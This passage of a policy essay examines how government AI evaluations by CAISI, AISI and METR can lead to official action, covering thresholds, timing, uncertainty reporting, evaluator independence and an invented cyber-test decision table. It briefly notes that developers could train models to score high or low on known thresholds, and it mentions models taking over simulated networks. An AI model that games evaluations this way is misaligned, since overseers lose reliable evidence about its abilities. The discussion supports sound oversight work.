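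If existing routes matter most, CAISI's tests should have the most effect on government purchasing. CAISI has evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek more than once, beginning in September 2025. But in January 2025, eight months before CAISI published anything about DeepSeek, NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use it, so those bans cannot have been a response to CAISI's tests.

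No agency has publicly credited CAISI's evaluations with changing what it bought. The evaluations may have reassured officials who had already excluded DeepSeek, which would be symbolic use. They were unlikely to change many federal purchases, because few agencies would have bought a Chinese model even after an excellent result. Comparing American models that an agency was seriously considering would be a fairer way to check whether purchasing gives tests more influence.

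In 2026 the administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract terms. This was its largest known purchasing decision about AI that year, and it had little to do with capability tests. Purchasing was an established way to act on AI, but in this case the administration used it because of a political quarrel.

### How little these cases can prove

Much of the evidence about June comes from anonymous officials and people close to the companies, who all had reasons to present events in their own way. Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter, and CAISI's assessments are not public. Journalists also hear about confrontations more often than about quiet cooperation. If CAISI privately told a developer about a flaw and the developer fixed it before release, the test would have worked without anyone outside knowing. The public record probably understates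 how much tests influence developers, and perhaps officials too.

The cases are also closely related. The June order, the GPT-5.6 request and the dispute over AISI's access happened within four months and involved many of the same people. Suppose the prediction about trusted messengers starts with a 50% chance of being true, and each episode is twice as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false. Three independent episodes would raise that chance to 89%. If all three reflect the habits of one White House, they count as little more than one episode, and one episode would raise it only to 67%.

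Anyone who draws predictions from the older research today already knows what happened in June and can choose the predictions that fit. A fairer test would use predictions written down before the next case. The most informative case would be an alarming result from CAISI or AISI about a company on good terms with its government, with no executive calling officials and no frightening story in the news. If officials acted on that result, predictions based on the trial evidence would have been too pessimistic about AI tests.

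## Designing AI evaluations that officials can act on

The people who test AI models choose what to test, what to settle with officials beforehand, and when and how to report, though they can't control whom the president listens to. In the talk on RAND's work, Wei advises evaluators to make these choices with policymakers in mind from the start. Wei bases this advice on experience and cites no study of whether it works, but some of the research on policy trials is relevant.

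### Name the decision and who makes it

Wei would first ask whether showing that a model has a certain ability would make policymakers act. They must care about the ability and have a way to respond, such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention. Evaluators can check this by writing down, before they build the test, which official will choose between which options, and by when. Under the June 2026 executive order, for example, the director of the NSA must decide whether a model counts as "covered". People may still learn something from a test that isn't tied to such a decision, but the results probably won't settle a policy question soon.

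The best evidence for starting with officials' priorities is the randomised trial in the US Congress, where go-betweens first asked offices about their priorities and those offices then cited research in more of their bills. But the offices also got meetings and briefings, so the early questions may not have caused the increase.

Wei accepts that evaluators who follow officials' priorities may end up testing abilities that are "not the most concerning in isolation". A unit that tested only for those priorities would miss dangers that officials had not yet heard of. Officials' existing powers may also be poorly suited to the danger. Export controls, one of Wei's examples, were a poor fit in the June order against Anthropic.

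The plan should name a post, not a person. CAISI had at least three heads between April and July 2026.

### Agree in advance which results lead to action

Before running a test, evaluators can show the official a few hypothetical results and ask what they would do about each. If the official would do the same thing every time, the test has no value for that decision, and the money should go to another test. If the answers differ, the evaluators and the official can write down the result at which the official's choice changes.

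It helps to discuss thresholds before anyone knows whose model will be tested. An official who admires a developer, or has quarrelled with it, may misread its results, as the Danish councillors misread figures that contradicted their politics. The Danish evidence is only indirect, and nobody has tested whether governments that agree on thresholds in advance act on more of their evaluation results.

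In 2024 AISI described a full set of thresholds as part of a "gold standard" for decisions about advanced AI, and noted that 27 countries and the EU had recognised that governments have a role in setting them. AISI still named none in its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview. On 3 December the British government told MPs that AISI will publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The government did not say whether the standards will include thresholds.

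Testers can't set a test's threshold alone, because the right one depends on the action threshold, which depends on how bad a delay and an attack would each be. Officials have to supply those judgments, and a new minister may reject a predecessor's.

### Use a procedure that already exists

The US cities mostly kept changes to messages they already sent and dropped new messages, probably in part because of organisational inertia. But that evidence comes from cheap letters and texts. In Latin America, existing routines did not lead governments to spend more on cash transfers that had done well in evaluations.

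For AI tests, the existing procedures include government purchasing, the report that developers send to the EU's AI Office before a release, and the American order's 30-day period of early government access, each of which allows a different kind of decision. The American review can't block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026), so evaluators who hope to stop a release need a different procedure.

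Outside evaluators also need to know the procedure. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had not published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders could not be sure which models it covered.

A procedure can also narrow what gets tested. The American order's benchmark covers cyber capabilities, so even an excellent test of biological risks would fall outside it.

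### Deliver results before the release

AISI's 2024 plan for meeting tight deadlines has three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another one to two weeks trying harder to bring out the model's abilities. The deepest tests, which involve many outside experts and sometimes human uplift studies, can take several weeks.

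Testing in tiers saves effort but takes time. If the first two tiers take two weeks each, they use 28 of the 30 days in the American order, leaving two days for the tests that matter most. When a model's predecessor has already caused alarm, evaluators should start the slow tests on the first day.

AISI also did not know how often a light test misses something that a deep one would find. It could learn this by picking some models at random for full testing even after a clean first tier. Without such checks, flaws in the first tier could go unnoticed, because the models it wrongly cleared would not get the tests that would reveal the mistake.

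Another way to save time is to have evaluators inside the company before a release is due. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate urgent findings. Developers use new models internally before they sell them, so some dangers begin before release. The escalation route matters more than the quarterly report, because a model released a week after one report can be in use for nearly three months before the next.

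The evidence that timing affects decisions comes mostly from case studies, such as Mexico's Progresa. Releasing results too early is also risky, as the New Jersey income experiment showed. Evaluators who release a provisional result should therefore state when the final one is due and which decisions the provisional result can support. For example, warning hospitals to install updates requires less certainty than withdrawing the model.

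### Report uncertainty, effort and an expiry date

Officials tend to neglect uncertainty, so the report should give results as counts, such as "three of ten attempts" rather than "30%". It can also give the range of true rates consistent with the result. The evidence for this advice is thin because it comes from online workers, who responded more sensibly to sample sizes than to confidence intervals, but the advice is easy to follow.

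A model's failure on a test means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried to make it succeed. The report should state how many attempts they made, how much computing power each one used, which tools the model had and whether its safeguards were off. It should also name the specific skill tested. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of low ability in the others.

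AISI lists changes that could call for a new test:

- a major update to the model
- new tools, such as web search
- extra training for a specialised field
- better software from outsiders for running models as agents

Nobody can watch for all of these, so a result also needs a fixed expiry date. The date matters most when a model fails a test, because better tools may overturn that result at any time. If a model has taken over a network once, that version can do it, and the result stays true even as its importance changes when defenders fix their systems. An official may wrongly read "valid until April" as a promise that nothing will happen before then.

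### Compare with earlier models and existing tools

Most officials learn nothing from a score on its own. Side-by-side descriptions helped US federal employees notice differences in impact, and Wei gives a further reason to compare a new model with one from several releases earlier. Each release may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so nobody ever sees cause for alarm, even though five successive improvements of 15% double the original ability. An evaluation report should therefore compare each new model with a fixed older model as well as with the latest rival.

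Comparing a model with existing tools shows what the model adds. If officials had known in June that other models could write the same exploit as Fable 5, they would have better understood what Amazon's jailbreak gave an attacker.

But companies can also use this comparison to justify too much risk. If three companies release similar models in turn, the second and third can truthfully say that theirs adds little to what is already available. Comparing each model with the fixed reference as well helps prevent this.

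Both comparisons can be unfair. If testers spend two weeks getting the best performance out of a new model but rerun an old one with its standard settings, part of the gap comes from their extra effort on the new model. AISI lists how much effort to spend on each comparison model as an open question.

### Keep a public version

METR's work at Anthropic is the best recent example of the benefits of inside access and the limits imposed by secrecy. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it is instead giving outsiders deep access and letting them publish their conclusions. Unlike the embedded units described earlier, which work inside government, these evaluators work inside the company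 they assess.

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took about two and a half full-time people and 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, internal data on training, and the dates when employees got access to each model. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

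No outside test could have produced this estimate, because part of the evidence concerned models that outsiders couldn't use. The estimate also affects when to retest, since a government that expects two years of progress in one year should retest sooner.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR handled this about as well as it could. It had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence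 had several plausible interpretations.

Legislators have run into the same problem. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, but said the details could speed up other developers. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument, because the risk of helping other developers is a good reason not to publish the evidence but a weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in private, even allowing for the risk of a leak.

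Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that expert judgment alone is a poor substitute for transparent evidence because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm. An accountant's signature is useful because readers know roughly what the accountant checked, which they don't yet know when an AI evaluator signs.

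A public version should at least give the question, method, effort and main result, with a note of who removed what. The AI Office is still working out the rules. It plans a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027, and its open questions include when a developer may redact or delay a report, and for how long (European Commission's *Call for participants*).

Nobody has shown that officials act more often on published results. A stronger reason to publish is that outsiders can catch mistakes. Outsiders corrected the finding that income payments broke up marriages, which they could do only because they were able to reanalyze the data.

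### A decision table for a cyber test

The table below is an invented example of how these choices might fit on one page, though the posts it names exist. Suppose AISI finishes testing an unreleased model on 11 January 2027. The model has made 60 attempts to take over each of two simulated company networks. One is undefended, like the network AISI used in April 2026, and the other has active defenders who respond to alarms.

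| Result | Action | Who decides | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: no takeover of either network | File the result and send it to the developer | AISI's chief technology officer | 12 April 2027 |
| Middle: at least one takeover of the undefended network, none of the defended one | Within five working days, warn organisations and tell them what to fix first | Head of the National Cyber Security Centre | 22 February 2027 |
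| High: at least one takeover of the defended network | Ask the developer to limit the model to vetted defenders until 10 February, and test its safeguards | Minister for AI | Safeguards by 3 February 2027 |

Below the table, the page would list the model's version, the amount of computing used per attempt, and the results for one older model and the best current competing model. It would also include a notice that a major update to the model invalidates the result, even before the retest date.

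The bands depend on what the model can get past, not on its success rate, because an attacker needs only one success and can often try again. The number of attempts in the test therefore matters. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of its first ten attempts, which would wrongly put it in the low band. With 60 independent attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. Running that many is expensive, since at up to 100 million tokens per attempt, the limit AISI set in April, 60 attempts on one network could use 6 billion tokens. Testers can save money by stopping work on a network after the first success, once someone has read the logs and ruled out cheating.

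At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the cyber abilities of the newest models grow by more than half in three months, so the low band's retest date should not be much later than it is. The middle band's date is earlier because a model in that band is closer to a result that would call for stronger action.

If a result falls in the high band, the request could go to the developer after two working days unless the minister refuses in writing. The developer could still turn it down. Making action the default might help if inertia is the main obstacle, but nobody has tested this with AI results.

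Mythos Preview's results put it at least in the middle band. Had officials used the table in April, it would have led to much the same guidance that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre issued, perhaps sooner. It would mainly have shown officials that nobody had run the test that separates the middle band from the high one.

### Whether fixed thresholds invite gaming

A developer that knows the threshold can train its model to score high or low on the test, whichever it prefers. Even without cheating, it can interpret unclear results in its own favor.

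Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how close such a call can be. Brinsa reports that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company this close to its own threshold has an obvious reason to prefer the lower reading, however honest its staff are, though this doesn't show that Anthropic acted in bad faith.

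The rule should therefore specify what happens when the estimate is uncertain. METR's main analysis of test scores in November found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that applies when the best estimate reaches 2 would not have taken effect, but one that applies when the top of the range reaches 2 would have. The second rule is better for an early warning, which is meant to give officials time to prepare.

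Evaluators can publish the bands and the actions but make gaming harder by keeping the tasks secret and replacing them often. The NSA's benchmark goes too far by hiding the threshold as well. Someone other than the developer should decide which band a result falls in.

Gaming would still happen without thresholds, and people would argue about what a result means only after everyone knew it and which reading suited them, which is roughly what happened in June. A stronger objection is that a table of thresholds covers only the dangers people thought of when they wrote it. Officials should be free to act on other evidence, provided they write down why.

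### Whether seeking influence biases evaluators

Evaluators who want access to companies have a reason to be polite, and METR has been unusually frank about this. In a pilot assessment of four companies in early 2026, METR let each company withdraw without public notice and challenged relatively few redactions. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor central to its conclusions, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, although officials may want them.

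METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for these assessments but accepts access and free tokens. This kind of support can still make an evaluator dependent on a company.

Yet METR still criticises the companies. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it agreed that the risk was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". Published criticism is some evidence of independence, though outsiders can't see the claims METR left out.

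Several proposals would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no reward that depends on their findings. They also want companies to use several evaluators and let those evaluators report where they disagree, which would limit the influence of any one evaluator that is friendly to the company.

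The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the Office discussed a draft with experts from 19 organisations in July. Evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. A score would help officials who have no time to investigate every evaluator, but an evaluator's dependence on the developer for access is harder to measure than ownership or fees. The Office is also considering cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators. Rotation limits friendships with the developer's staff, but it also replaces evaluators just as they learn how the company works.

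*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that the American order use assessors who take no money from developers. At present the NSA's director sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would act as outside assessors, while government agencies would keep the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. But they work for the agencies whose standards they would be checking, so they would be better protected from company pressure than from government pressure. Their assessments would also take up part of a 30-day period that is already short.

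The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) goes further, proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help fund them from industry fees, and assign them to companies. This comes closest to solving METR's problem, because an auditor would no longer need a company's goodwill to get the next job. But the fees would be optional, so a developer that disliked its auditors might leave the system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

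These proposals deal mainly with pressure from companies. Evaluators who want ministers' attention may also be tempted to exaggerate alarming results, or to avoid questions that would embarrass the government, as some policy evaluation units seem to have done. Fixing the bands and the number of attempts in advance makes exaggeration harder. To keep asking awkward questions, a testing unit could reserve part of its budget, say a fifth, for tests that no official has requested. Officials would probably use fewer of those results, and a minister looking for savings might cut those tests first.
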